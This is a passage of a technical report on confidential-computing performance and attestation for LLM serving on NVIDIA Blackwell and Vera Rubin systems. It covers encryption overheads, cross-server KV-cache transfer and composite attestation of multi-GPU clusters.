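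The operator can also submit less often by using CUDA graphs. The software records a sequence of kernels once, then starts the whole sequence with one command. In the synthetic test, protection made a step take 2.4 times as long when the CPU submitted every kernel separately, but only 1.04 times as long when one graph covered the whole step. Real engines rarely fit a whole step into one graph. vLLM divides its graph at every attention layer, so it still made about 185 submissions.

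### When the CPU has to wait

The largest losses came from how serving software reads each new token back from the GPU. Normally the CPU requests a copy of the token and prepares the next step without waiting for it. In confidential mode, the same request makes the CPU wait until the copy finishes, and the GPU runs out of work in the meantime.

On SGLang, another common serving engine, this reduced throughput by 34 to 39% for Qwen3-8B on a single GPU. With 64 requests at once, the GPU was busy 57% of the time instead of 74%. Asad and Grunseid tested the released version of SGLang, so an operator who simply turned on confidential mode could expect a similar loss.

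A patch fixes this by letting a separate thread wait for the copy while the main thread continues. It cut the time per token on one GPU from 8.68 ms to 5.63 ms, about the same as without protection. Asad and Grunseid then tested the larger Qwen2.5-72B with the patch and found losses of under 1% for most loads, and 6.5% at worst for long prompts and outputs. The model's size probably also reduced the loss. On a single H200, Verma and Drean measured a loss of 8% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model but only 1% for a 70-billion-parameter one.

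Yin and Wang traced losses of 13 to 27% in vLLM on B300s to the same kind of waiting. vLLM normally saves about 3 ms per step by overlapping copies with computation, but in confidential mode the overlap added about 4 ms. Turning it off with a single setting recovered 57% of the loss for one model.

Confidential mode also disables the GPU's precise timers, because a program could use small timing differences to infer secrets. Serving software uses these timers to find the fastest version of each kernel, so without them it may choose a slow one. NVIDIA's patches use a different clock.

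### What encryption takes from NVLink

Protection also slows traffic between GPUs. Asad and Grunseid measured the slowdown on four B200s. Bandwidth fell by about 11% when the GPUs' copy engines moved the data and by about 18% when their main processors did. A short write from one GPU to another took 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7.

The paper wrongly lists a 10% loss in NCCL speed for both operations it tested. All-reduce speed fell from 185 to 156 GB per second, a 16% loss, and all-to-all speed fell from 149 to 130 GB per second, a 13% loss. These larger losses weaken the paper's claim that NCCL hides part of the encryption overhead.

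The paper's PCIe speeds are also inconsistent. Two tables show about 10 GB per second for large transfers from the CPU to a protected GPU, but a later passage gives 3.5 GB per second. Verma and Drean measured 4 to 11 GB per second for the same kind of transfer, so the test method may explain the difference. The difference matters little once a model is running, because the weights stay on the GPUs.

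Asad and Grunseid treat the NVLink overhead as proportional to the number of bytes sent. Verma and Drean also found a delay on every exchange, however small. On their B300s, large transfers kept 89% of their bandwidth, but each exchange took 10 to 15 microseconds longer. On H200s, where NVLink carries unencrypted data, the delay was 9 to 13 microseconds, so encryption can't be the main cause. Verma and Drean suspect bookkeeping in NVIDIA's firmware.

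Such a delay could add 0.65 to 0.98 ms to every step for Llama-3.1-8B, which needs 65 all-reduces per token. However, Asad and Grunseid's patched eight-GPU server showed no measurable loss of speed with one request at a time, when a fixed delay should be easiest to see. The server's own all-reduce code may avoid most of the delay.

### How a large model performed

Asad and Grunseid's main serving test used MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model with 229 billion parameters, on patched SGLang. The server handled 32 requests at once, each with a prompt of 1,024 tokens and a reply of 2,048. With tensor parallelism across eight GPUs, protection reduced throughput by 3.6% in one session and 2.8% in another. Both figures come from the medians of five runs in each mode.

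With tensor parallelism across four GPUs, the loss in serving speed was only 1.5%. The four GPUs still produced 94% as many tokens per second as the eight, because this model uses only 6 billion parameters per token and so gained little from the other four.

The loss is smaller with four GPUs partly because there is less encrypted traffic, which is the explanation Asad and Grunseid give. But by the all-reduce formula given earlier, each GPU moves 1.5 activation vectors per all-reduce in a group of four and 1.75 in a group of eight, a difference of only 14%. Each of the four GPUs also does twice as much of the calculation, so communication takes up a smaller share of its time.

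The length of the reply matters more than the number of GPUs. With the same prompts on eight GPUs, the loss fell steadily as replies grew:

| Tokens in the reply | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|
| 256 | 14.4% |
| 512 | 10.1% |
| 1,024 | 7.0% |
| 2,048 | 1.1% |

A server processes the whole prompt at once but generates the reply one token at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B, each all-reduce combines 8 MB for a 1,024-token prompt, and the GPUs wait while the encrypted data crosses NVLink. For each new token, it combines only 8 KB per request. Encryption therefore delays prompt processing more than it delays each new token, and a long reply adds many of these shorter delays to the initial one.

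The 1.1% at the end of the table is probably too low. It comes from a single run, and Asad and Grunseid put the noise in single runs at about two percentage points. Repeated tests at the same setting gave about 3%, and another single run gave 4.8%. The downward trend is much larger than the noise, so a service that gives short answers to long prompts will probably still lose more speed than one that writes long replies.

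### Why expert and data parallelism can cost less

An operator can avoid all-reduces in the attention layers by using data parallelism there, with a full copy of the attention weights on every GPU. The much larger expert layers then use expert parallelism.

Asad and Grunseid tested this arrangement and tensor-parallel attention as prompts grew, with replies of 256 tokens:

| Prompt length | Loss with tensor-parallel attention (MiniMax-M2.7, four GPUs) | Loss with data-parallel attention (Qwen3.5-397B, eight GPUs) |
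|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 9.0% | 11.1% |
| 8,000 tokens | 12.6% | 8.3% |
| 16,000 tokens | 11.4% | 2.2% |
| 32,000 tokens | 14.5% | 1.9% |

The all-reduces probably explain the opposite trends. With tensor parallelism, a longer prompt adds encrypted traffic in the attention layers, whereas without it the main addition is calculation, which protection doesn't slow.

But the comparison can't show how large the advantage is, because the models and the number of GPUs also differ. Both runs also disabled overlap between copies and computation. In SGLang's normal configuration, with 32,000-token prompts and 2,048-token replies, MiniMax-M2.7 showed no measurable loss even with eight-way tensor parallelism. Expert parallelism also sends many small messages, which are most affected by the slower short writes.

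Asad and Grunseid expect pipeline parallelism to cost almost nothing, since it moves so little data, but they report no test of it.

### Which unprotected server is the right comparison?

In a 2026 post, NVIDIA reported its own test of Qwen3.5-397B on B300 GPUs with patched SGLang. Throughput fell by 1.0% to 7.5%, depending on the number of requests and prompt length. The post's headline figure is 98% of normal performance, but only two of the fourteen settings tested reached that. The post omits how many GPUs shared the model and how NVIDIA divided it among them.

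NVIDIA's unprotected server ran without the symmetric-memory option, so it may not have used the multicast that confidential mode blocks. The test therefore doesn't measure how much speed an operator loses by switching from the fastest unprotected configuration to confidential mode.

*Blackwell NVLink Breaks Confidential Compute, 61% Regression Reported*, an AI-generated news item from gentic.news, reports a much larger loss for the same model and engine. It credits the 61% figure to a GitHub ticket from the cloud company Verda that the research firm SemiAnalysis publicised. It gives no baseline, number of GPUs or software version, so the figure is weak evidence by itself. The table lists it alongside the better-documented results.

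| Test | Model and GPUs | Software | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | MiniMax-M2.7, eight B200s | SGLang, patched | 2.8–3.6% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Qwen3-8B, one B200 | SGLang, unpatched | 34–39% |
| NVIDIA | Qwen3.5-397B, B300s, number not given | SGLang, patched | 1.0–7.5% |
| Verma and Drean | Kimi K2.6, eight B300s | vLLM, unpatched | 32–57% |
| gentic.news | Qwen3.5-397B, GPUs not given | SGLang, version not given | 61% |

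The 61% figure and NVIDIA's figures could both be correct if they use different baselines. Suppose an unprotected server generates 100 tokens per second with multicast and 42 without it, and the protected server generates 39. The protected server is then 61% slower than the unprotected server with multicast and 7% slower than the one without it.

But this would require multicast to more than double the unprotected server's speed, which seems unlikely for a feature that speeds up only communication. Unpatched software is a likely second cause. If the wait for each token cut the server to 65% of its original speed, and the loss of multicast cut it to 60% of that, the server would also end up at 39%. These numbers are only illustrative, but Verma and Drean's results show that unpatched software can lose more than half its speed.

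Losing multicast can also slow a server indirectly. Verma and Drean point out that some fast routines use multicast for only a small part of their work, yet the software turns them off completely when multicast is missing. NVIDIA's patch lets one such routine use ordinary shared GPU memory instead. This contradicts gentic.news's claim that the whole loss is a permanent result of the hardware design. Verda now advertises confidential computing on multi-GPU B300 and B200 servers at "up to 99% of full speed", but its one-line announcement includes no data.

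Asad and Grunseid's unprotected baseline seems fairer than NVIDIA's in one respect. It apparently kept the multicast version of the fused all-reduce routine, since they describe the version without multicast as specific to confidential mode. They don't mention the symmetric-memory option.

Each kind of baseline suits a different purpose. An engineer who wants to isolate the slowdown from encryption should use identical software in the protected and unprotected runs. An operator deciding whether to offer attested serving should compare the best protected configuration with the best unprotected one, because those are the actual options.

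The reported slowdown also depends on how it is calculated. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, report throughput gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% for two models on a single H100. They divide the difference by the protected speed. Dividing by the unprotected speed, as the other tests do, gives 15.0% and 17.5%.

### Choosing how to split an attested model

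A 3% loss in speed means an operator needs about 3% more GPUs for the same work. A 35% loss means 54% more, so a dishonest operator has a strong reason to leave protection off and an honest one has a reason not to offer it. Improving the software is therefore more urgent than changing the sharding.

The measurements support splitting a model across as few GPUs as it reasonably needs. At 4 bits per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up 500 GB and fits on four B200s, with about 230 GB left for the KV cache. An eight-GPU server could therefore hold two copies instead of one copy split eight ways. Verma and Drean recommend this arrangement for services that need fast responses. In their tests with a single request, Kimi K2.6 kept 59% of its normal speed when split across four GPUs and 46% when split across eight. With 128 requests, the figures were 73% and 68%.

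A mixture-of-experts model that handles long prompts may do better with data-parallel attention and expert parallelism. Each GPU must then hold a full copy of the attention weights, which leaves less memory for the KV cache.

With two copies, the user also needs evidence about both. The operator could run them in one confidential VM, whose CPU report would cover the serving software for both, or give each copy its own VM and its own set of reports. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how long attestation takes, but NVIDIA says it typically happens once, at startup, and doesn't delay individual requests. Attesting the extra copies should therefore slow serving very little.

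Fitting a model onto fewer GPUs may also require quantising it. An audit of the 16-bit version does not cover the 4-bit one, so the operator would need an audit of the version it serves. The operator has less choice with a 16-bit trillion-parameter model, which needs a second server, and Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers.

The software patches need the same care, because a verifier with reference values only for the released version of SGLang would reject the faster, patched server. The operator has to publish the patched code and its reference values, and someone has to check that the changes affect only speed.

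## Beyond one server: whole racks and the network between servers

Some models need more GPUs than a single server holds. Kimi recommends at least 64 accelerators for its K3 model, for example. An operator could rent one rack in which NVLink joins 72 GPUs, or connect eight ordinary servers over Ethernet or InfiniBand, a fast network common in supercomputers. Either way, the model spans several confidential VMs, because each VM runs on the CPUs of one machine. The hospital then depends on all of those VMs and on everything that carries data between them.

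### One NVLink network, many operating systems

In NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 rack, 72 GPUs can exchange partial sums as if they were in one server. But the rack is divided into 18 trays, each with two CPUs, four GPUs and its own operating system. A confidential VM that took up a whole tray would have four GPUs, so a model spread over the rack would need 18 VMs sharing one NVLink network.

Distributing link keys is harder in a rack than in a single server. In an eight-GPU server, one driver has an encrypted session with every GPU and could send each one its keys. In a rack, each VM's driver would have sessions with only its own four GPUs, so the 18 drivers would need a way to agree on keys. The rack's 72 GPUs also form 2,556 pairs, compared with 28 in the server. One key for the whole rack would be simpler than a key for each pair, but then a single compromised GPU could read all the traffic.

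Each VM also depends on the software in the others. Suppose 17 trays run the approved serving program, but the operator has altered the program in tray 9. The GPUs in tray 9 are genuine and have current firmware, so they hold valid link keys and can decrypt what other GPUs send them. The altered program could read the partial sums and send back false ones that produce whatever total the operator chooses. On Hopper, this attack required splicing a device into the links, but in a rack one altered program would be enough. The hospital therefore needs evidence about the software on every tray as well as about the GPUs.

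The switches are harder to check too. On Hopper, one VM controls all four switches and collects their reports. A rack's switches have their own trays and serve all 18 VMs, so no single VM can control them. A verifier would probably have to collect their evidence through the data centre's management network.

### Confidential mode on Grace Blackwell racks

GB200 and GB300 racks use NVIDIA's Grace CPU, and public statements about their support for confidential computing are hard to reconcile. In the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*, a user asked whether all Grace Blackwell chips lacked the feature or only the small GB10. The reply was "This is specific to the GB10", which implies that the GB200 supports it.

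NVIDIA required a CPU with AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX for a confidential computing release that used its 570-series drivers. NVIDIA's Grace CPU is an Arm design and has neither, so it would need Arm's CCA or some substitute to host confidential VMs.

Supermicro's *Secure AI* advertises support for confidential VMs and containers on the GB300 NVL72 rack. This is weak evidence that the rack supports them, because the same marketing copy also covers an eight-GPU server with different CPUs.

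More specific news came on 21 October 2026. According to 界面新闻's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), NVIDIA extended confidential computing support to Grace Blackwell NVL72 racks, and Google Cloud is extending it to its A4X Max machines, which use the GB300 version. If support arrived only then, the earlier statements probably described hardware capabilities that customers could not yet use.

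On the same day, NVIDIA introduced Confidential Bare Metal, in which a customer runs its own software on dedicated servers without the cloud company's hypervisor. Grace racks may avoid the CPU problem this way, since a bare-metal server doesn't need confidential VMs. 界面新闻 does not report which deployment modes work on which systems, or how many GPUs one attestation covers.

Bare metal protects the AI lab rather than users such as the hospital, whom this kind of attestation usually serves. NVIDIA describes AI labs that "operate and verify the environment themselves" and keep the infrastructure provider outside the trusted boundary, so the lab can keep its weights secret from the cloud company. But to the hospital, the lab is the operator, and it now controls the machine at the lowest level. The hospital would need hardware-signed measurements of the operating system and serving software that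 the lab started on every tray, and assurance that the lab can't log in afterwards and change them.

### The claim for Vera Rubin

NVIDIA calls its next rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, "the first rack-scale trusted execution environment" (TEE) in an article republished by the technology reseller WWT. The rack has 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs. That implies that GB200 and GB300 racks do not form a single TEE, even if each of their trays can run in a confidential mode.

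NVIDIA's June 2026 datasheet describes a single TEE that spans all the CPUs, GPUs and the NVLink fabric, with attestation services. VentureBeat reports that the rack encrypts every bus. The datasheet also lists full confidential computing support for the Vera CPU, which may be the main improvement over Grace. None of this explains how the parts authenticate each other, or whether a user would receive one report for the rack or more than a hundred.

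In the abstract of a June 2026 conference talk, NVIDIA engineers Nertney and Gilson (2026) called it a challenge to attest so many GPUs, CPUs and NVSwitches as one system, and promised to present the company's "multi-node solution". "Multi-node" suggests that the rack still runs many operating systems and that NVIDIA joins them through attestation, rather than putting all 72 GPUs in one VM.

They also listed problems that the industry still had to solve together. One was binding separate components into a trusted subsystem so that an operator can't relay another machine's evidence or substitute a part. For example, an operator could answer for flawed switches with reports from good ones, and a rack has far more parts to substitute than a single server. The datasheet's "unified" environment is best read as a design goal until NVIDIA publishes how the binding works.

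Switches are a notable item on that list because NVIDIA documents no switch reports for eight-GPU Blackwell servers. If Rubin switches forwarded only ciphertext, a user would have less need to check them. But the datasheet also advertises SHARP, which adds up GPUs' partial results inside the network, and a switch has to read numbers to add them. The datasheet doesn't specify whether SHARP is unavailable in confidential mode, as CUDA's multicast functions are on Blackwell, or whether the switches handle plaintext and users have to trust them.

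Operators can replace a switch tray without interrupting the rack, another selling point that creates a problem for attestation. A report from startup does not cover a tray installed an hour later, which matters if the switches handle plaintext. In that case, the rack would have to attest each new tray before sending traffic through it, and a remote user would need evidence that it does.

NVIDIA announced the rack's confidential computing at the CES trade show in January 2026, with partners' systems due in the second half of the year, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026). NVIDIA now says the rack is in full production. ServerNews' *Google Cloud и NVIDIA запустят в ноябре инстансы на базе Vera Rubin* (2026) reported in October that Google's Vera Rubin machines, called A5X, would become generally available in Europe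 in November.

Access to a Vera Rubin rack does not necessarily include its confidential mode. When NVIDIA announced A5X as a bare-metal product, it listed confidential VMs separately, and those used Blackwell GPUs. The October expansion that 界面新闻 reported lists eight-GPU Rubin servers with x86 CPUs but not the Vera Rubin NVL72. NVIDIA may already have counted the rack as supported, so the omission is only weak evidence that the rack lacks support.

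| System | What NVIDIA has announced | What the technical descriptions cover | What customers can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-GPU B200 or B300 server | One confidential VM with encrypted NVLink | Setup steps and attestation examples, but not the key exchange | Working systems, which outside researchers have tested |
| GB200 or GB300 NVL72 | Support for confidential computing, October 2026 | Deployment modes in general terms | Google Cloud is extending support to GB300 racks |
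| Vera Rubin NVL72 | One TEE for the whole rack | An outline of the attestation problem | Racks are in production, but a public confidential offering is unconfirmed |

AMD's competing rack, Helios, also joins 72 GPUs, so a buyer should ask AMD the same questions about keys, switches and the software on each CPU.

For most models, one confidential rack would remove the need for a network between servers. The Vera Rubin NVL72 has 20.7 TB of GPU memory, enough for K3's weights at 16 bits per parameter (5.6 TB) with plenty left for the KV cache. But NVIDIA describes the protected area as covering the CPUs, GPUs and NVLink, and does not mention the rack's network cards. Data that leaves the rack needs its own protection, as does data that leaves an ordinary server.

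### Why operators separate prefill from decode

Servers exchange the most data when an operator runs the two stages of answering a prompt on different servers. In the *prefill* stage, the model processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of calculation. In the *decode* stage, it generates one token at a time and spends much of its time reading memory. Large services often separate the stages because each suits different hardware.

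Prefill and decode can run on different companies' chips. NVIDIA and Cerebras, which makes processors the size of a silicon wafer, announced such a system on 1 December 2026. According to Voltgrid News' *Cerebras-NVIDIA Collaboration* (2026), NVIDIA's GB300s handle prefill, Cerebras's CS-3 handles decode, and NVIDIA's Dynamo software coordinates them. The companies had not named any customers or published benchmarks.

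The decode server needs the KV cache that the prefill server built from the prompt. For each token, every layer stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and each set has 1,024 numbers of 2 bytes each. The cache therefore takes up

32 × 2 × 1,024 × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes per token,

or about 4.2 GB for a prompt of 32,000 tokens.

Without confidential mode, the network card can use GPUDirect RDMA to read the cache straight from the GPU's memory and send it to a network card in the other server. That card writes it into the decode GPU's memory. A 400-gigabit link carries 50 GB per second, so the transfer takes about 0.08 seconds.

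### The same transfer in confidential mode

Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode blocks GPUDirect RDMA entirely. The firewall that keeps the host from reading the GPU's protected memory over PCIe must also block other PCIe devices, including the network card, because the operator controls them. The network card also lacks the keys that the GPU shares with its VM.

The cache therefore has to pass through both CPUs:

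1. The prefill GPU encrypts a block of the cache and places it in a bounce buffer in its server's memory.
2. The VM on that server decrypts the block into its private memory.
3. The VM encrypts the block again, with a key it shares with the VM on the decode server, and puts the result in unprotected memory that the network card can reach.
4. The card sends the block to the decode server's card, which writes it to unprotected memory there.
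5. The decode server's VM decrypts the block, encrypts it for its own GPU and places it in another bounce buffer.
6. The decode GPU fetches the block, checks its tag and decrypts it.

GPU confidential mode protects data between a GPU and its own VM, but it does not provide the encryption in step 3. If the serving software sent the cache over an unencrypted network connection, the operator could read it in transit, even though both GPUs and both VMs would pass attestation. The hospital therefore has to know that the measured serving software encrypts its network traffic.

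The detour is also slow. Network cards and GPUs normally transfer data quickly through *pinned* memory, which the operating system does not move. Asad and Grunseid's confidential VMs did not support pinned buffers, so the cache had to use the same encrypted path as other PCIe traffic.

The gap between their two figures for copies to the GPU, about 10 and 3.5 GB per second, matters here because the cache crosses this path for every request. At 10 GB per second, copying the 4.2 GB cache out of the first GPU takes 0.42 seconds, and copying it into the second takes another 0.42 seconds. Including the network transfer between them, the total is 0.92 seconds instead of 0.08. At the lower speed, the copy into the second GPU alone takes 1.2 seconds.

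Software can hide part of this delay by sending the first layers' cache while the GPU is still processing later ones. It can also spread the encryption across more GPUs, which Asad and Grunseid recommend over adding threads. On their system, each GPU's encrypted session runs on one CPU core, and transfers to the GPU slowed from 10.2 GB per second with one thread to 5.4 with 16. If tensor parallelism divides the cache evenly among eight GPUs, each has to move only 0.52 GB, which takes about 0.05 seconds. This estimate assumes that each of the eight sessions runs as fast as one does alone, which Asad and Grunseid did not test.

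Incoming caches could also delay other users. Phala's *TEE is Really Fast on Nvidia Blackwell* (2026), a company's summary of the measurements in *The Serialized Bridge*, describes transfers between the CPU and GPU as running one at a time within each CUDA context, the state a program keeps on the GPU. A decode server copies each new token back to the CPU, and those copies may have to wait behind the blocks of an incoming cache. By Asad and Grunseid's figures, a 64 MB block takes about 7 ms, longer than the 6.8 ms their protected server needed to generate a token for each of eight users. A 1 MB block takes only 0.14 ms, but sending the whole cache in blocks of that size takes 0.58 seconds instead of 0.43.

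### Which kinds of traffic can tolerate the detour

Small messages have a different problem, because each one has a fixed cost however little it carries. Asad and Grunseid's results imply that even a 4 KB transfer across protected PCIe takes about 30 microseconds. An exchange between servers crosses PCIe twice, so it takes at least 60. This gives rough estimates for Llama-3.1-8B on two servers, leaving out the network itself:

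| What the servers exchange | Amount of data | Time on protected PCIe |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, with a pipeline between the servers | At least 8 KB per token | About 0.06 ms per token |
| Partial sums, with tensor parallelism between the servers | 65 exchanges per token | About 4 ms per token |
| The KV cache of a 32,000-token prompt | 4.2 GB per request | About 0.8 seconds per request |

A pipeline between servers would hardly slow down, but tensor parallelism would become impractical, because 4 ms is nearly as long as the 4.5 ms that Asad and Grunseid's smaller test model took for a whole unprotected step. Operators already prefer a pipeline between servers for speed, and confidential mode strengthens the case for it.

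These estimates are calculated from tests on a single server. Asad and Grunseid did not measure transfers between servers, and they described using separate servers for prefill and decode only as a harder problem in confidential mode. A real system could do worse than the estimates if its software copies data more often, or better if it overlaps the steps.

### An attested channel between the VMs

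The two VMs can protect the cache themselves if they share a key, but each must first verify that the other is a confidential VM running approved software. Otherwise, the prefill VM might encrypt the hospital's data and send it to an ordinary machine, where the operator can read it.

The VMs could check each other like this:

1. Each VM creates a key pair and keeps the private key in its encrypted memory.
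2. Each sends the other a nonce.
3. Each asks its CPU for a report that includes a hash of its own public key and the other VM's nonce. It sends the report with its public key and the evidence from its GPUs.
4. Each checks what it received against reference values.
5. They agree on a session key through a Diffie-Hellman exchange and sign their messages with the private keys from step 1.

The hash in step 3 prevents a relay attack. The operator could forward a genuine report from a good VM, but could not sign the key exchange in step 5, because the private key never leaves that VM. Without the hash, the VMs could attest correctly and still set up an encrypted connection with the operator's machine.

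With this channel, the hospital does not have to trust the network card or see evidence about it, because the card, like the cables and switches beyond it, handles only ciphertext. The card can still drop or delay messages and see their size and timing. The size of a cache shows roughly how long the prompt was, since each token adds 131 KB.

The serving software also has to authenticate the label that connects a cache to a request. If the prefill server sends caches for two patients and the labels travel separately without protection, the operator could swap the labels. The decode server would then answer each question using the other patient's notes, even though every block had a valid tag. AES-GCM can include a label when it calculates the tag, without encrypting the label, which would let the decode server detect the swap.

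The method works with current hardware, but the data still has to pass through both CPUs, and the network encryption takes processor time. One of Asad and Grunseid's CPU cores could encrypt at most 13.9 GB per second, so the 4.2 GB cache would occupy a core at each end for 0.3 seconds. Unlike the GPU sessions, this work can run on several cores at once.

### Encryption in the network card

Many network cards can encrypt traffic themselves, which saves the CPU from doing it, but this protects the data only from the card onward. In a confidential VM without TDISP, the card can't reach private memory, so the VM would have to leave the plaintext cache in memory that the operator can read. Encryption in the card would then protect the cache from someone who taps the cable between the servers, but not from the operator.

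Attesting the card would not solve this. Even if the evidence showed that the card runs genuine firmware and encrypts everything it sends, the operator could still read the cache before the card fetched it.

Who controls the card is especially important for a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor and operating system. *AI networking adds security* (Albertson, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's new Scale-In technology uses its BlueField-4 DPU and DOCA software to secure large AI data centres. This can help an operator keep out intruders, but it protects a user from the operator only if the user can check the programs on the card as well as NVIDIA's firmware, because the operator may have installed those programs.

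### Admitting both the GPU and the card

Asad and Grunseid expect TDISP to restore GPUDirect RDMA. If a VM could admit both its GPU and its network card to its protected area, data could move between them without the bounce buffers. Both devices and their drivers would have to support TDISP, which was not yet shipping on Asad and Grunseid's system.

This design requires trusting the card, because the card receives the cache unencrypted. The VM should check the card's certificate, firmware measurements and locked settings before admitting it, as it would for a GPU. A card with flawed firmware could copy the hospital's prompt or change the cache, and the GPU could not detect either.

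TDISP protects the plaintext cache only as far as the card. The card must then encrypt the cache before sending it across the network's cables and switches, so both hardware remedies are needed.

The VMs would still have to attest each other. The two cards need a shared key, and if the host supplied it, the operator would know it. The VMs could instead agree on a key through the attested channel, and each could load it into its own card. Each VM would also need to know that the other had checked its own card, since the cache is exposed at both ends. The attested channel would then carry only keys and evidence, while the cache took the faster route.

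A GPU could in principle encrypt the cache for the GPU in the other server, so that the card would transfer only ciphertext over RDMA and would not need to be trusted. Hopper's copy engines already encrypt data for another GPU in the same server, which suggests this is feasible, but NVIDIA would have to allow RDMA to some part of the GPU's memory in confidential mode.

| Method | Must the user trust the card? | Should the card be attested? | Does it avoid the detour through the CPUs? |
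|---|---|---|---|
| Attested channel between VMs | No | No | No |
| Encryption in the card, without TDISP | Yes, and the host's memory too | It would not be enough | No |
| TDISP for the GPU and card, plus encryption in the card | Yes | Yes, in both servers | Yes, once hardware supports it |
| Encryption from GPU to GPU across the network | No | No | Yes, but only a hypothetical design |

For now, an operator who wants to protect users from itself should encrypt traffic between the VMs and accept the slower transfer. An operator who can fit both stages into one eight-GPU server can avoid the slower transfer, since the cache can then cross encrypted NVLink in a few milliseconds.

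### A second server can hold a different model

The decode server needs its own copy of the weights, and it generates almost every token the user sees. An operator could run the audited 16-bit model for prefill and a 4-bit version that is cheaper to run for decode. Quantising the weights doesn't change the number of layers or the size of the keys and values, so the 4-bit model could continue from the prefill server's cache. A user who attested only the prefill server would not detect the substitution.

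The software that assigns requests adds to the problem, because a coordinator such as Dynamo chooses the decode server for each request, and the operator may run it outside any confidential VM. The prefill VM should therefore check the chosen server itself and send the cache only if the check passes. If the CPU's measurement of the prefill VM covers the code for this check, the hospital has some assurance about the decode server without contacting it.

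That code has more to check when a service mixes manufacturers. If the service uses GB300s for prefill and a CS-3 for decode, NVIDIA's certificates and reference values cover only the prefill side. The verifier would also need equivalent evidence from Cerebras about the CS-3, which generates the answer.

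## Combining many attestation reports into one claim about a cluster

A model that runs on four Blackwell servers with eight GPUs each comes with 36 attestation reports, four for the confidential VMs and 32 for the GPUs. If the hospital checks them all and every signature, nonce and measurement is correct, it knows that four genuine confidential VMs and 32 genuine GPUs with approved firmware were running somewhere when it sent its challenge. It still doesn't know whether those GPUs are attached to those VMs, whether the VMs work together, or whether any of them handled its prompt.

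A dishonest operator could keep one well-maintained cluster for answering attestation challenges and serve customers from a cheaper one. Every report would be genuine, but none would describe the machines that process the patient notes. The hospital therefore needs a single claim that these particular devices form one cluster and that the hospital's connection leads to that cluster.

### What composite attestation means

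Composite attestation produces one result for a system whose parts each have their own evidence. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a large network router with several slots, each of which attests itself. Only the main slot, which they call the *lead attester*, can communicate with the verifier. It collects the other slots' evidence, adds evidence about the layout of the whole router, and sends everything to the verifier. The same pattern works across machines, since several linked routers can act as one, with a main router as the lead attester. A serving cluster could use this pattern with servers in place of routers.

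According to *Taxonomy of Composite Attesters* (Richardson, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026), this definition doesn't specify whether each part signs its own evidence, or whether the lead attester checks that evidence or only forwards it. If the parts don't sign, a dishonest lead attester could invent their evidence. The paper also divides the verifier's work into two jobs. "Verifier le petit" examines the components, and "Verifier le grand" examines how they are arranged. The hospital's 36 valid reports complete only the first job.

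IETF's *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* defines a format for combining the evidence. A token can contain submodules, one for each part of the system, in three forms:

- plain claims, for a part without a signing key, which the outer token's signature covers
- a nested token, which a part has signed with its own key
- a hash of claims that travel separately

NVIDIA uses hashes to tie its overall token to the separate one for each device.

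Nesting one signed token inside another binds the inner token to the outer one. The IETF warns that if the two were sent side by side, an attacker could replace a faulty part's evidence with good evidence from another device. But the outer signature shows only that the signer included the inner token, so the signer also needs some way to know that the part belongs to the same machine.

Sun, Krishnamurthy and Golizadeh Mojarad (2026), in *An EAT Profile for Composite Platform Attestation*, apply the format to a whole server. They work at Microsoft and NVIDIA, and their September 2026 draft starts from the same problem as the hospital's: checking a server with N devices takes N exchanges, and no signed document covers the whole machine. In their design, the server's own root of trust, such as a security chip, is the lead attester:

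1. The verifier sends one nonce, and every device includes it in its evidence.
2. A program collects the evidence and gives the lead attester a hash of each piece, with a label such as `env.gpu.0`.
3. The lead attester signs a token that contains the nonce, its own measurements and all the hashes.
4. The verifier checks that token, recomputes the hashes, and checks each device's own signature.

Any change to the evidence would make a hash check or a device's signature check fail, so nobody has to trust the collecting program to keep the evidence intact. The program could still omit or mislabel a device before the lead attester signs. To detect this, the verifier needs a separate list of the devices the server should contain.

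Sun and colleagues leave out attestation by tenants and protection against relay attacks on the server's internal connections. Their format therefore suits an operator checking its own servers better than a tenant, such as a hospital, checking the operator. A separate IETF (2026) draft defines evidence for devices assigned to a confidential VM, and a composite token could contain that evidence.

### Intel's joint token

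Intel already offers composite attestation for one server. Its Trust Authority service produces a joint token for a TDX confidential VM and up to eight NVIDIA GPUs:

1. Intel's client software obtains a report from the CPU and evidence from each GPU, and sends them to the service.
2. The service checks the CPU report itself and normally forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA's remote service, NRAS.
3. NRAS returns its own signed token.
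4. Intel's service checks that token's certificate and places the results inside a larger token, which it signs.

*Remote Attestation with Multiple Verifiers* (Deshpande, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes general arrangements for dividing the work between verifiers in this way. Dividing the work adds a dependency, because Intel's service issues no joint token if it needs NRAS and cannot reach it.

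In one of Intel's samples, a single GPU with mismatched firmware makes the overall result false, and the details identify that GPU. Another sample token is valid for only five minutes, so the hospital can't treat it as lasting proof.

Only Intel's signature, the single request that produced the token, and the nonce that the GPUs share connect the parts of the joint token. None of these shows that the GPUs are attached to the VM. Intel's instructions allow the GPUs to be on a "local or remote" server, as long as that server also runs their driver. The GPUs' nonce does not appear in the sample's section on the VM, and Intel does not explain how the two sections' nonces are related. The hospital therefore relies on the VM's measured software to collect evidence from the right GPUs, as it does when it binds a single device to a VM.

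The hospital also has to check more than the overall result, which covers only the GPUs. In the sample, the GPUs' result is "true", but the CPU platform's status is "OutOfDate", with six Intel security advisories.

A proposed format, *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026), defines an optional claim called `ear_all_submods_bound`. Its value is "true", "false" or "unknown", depending on whether the verifier can prove that the parts are bound to each other. The draft does not specify how the verifier should establish this.

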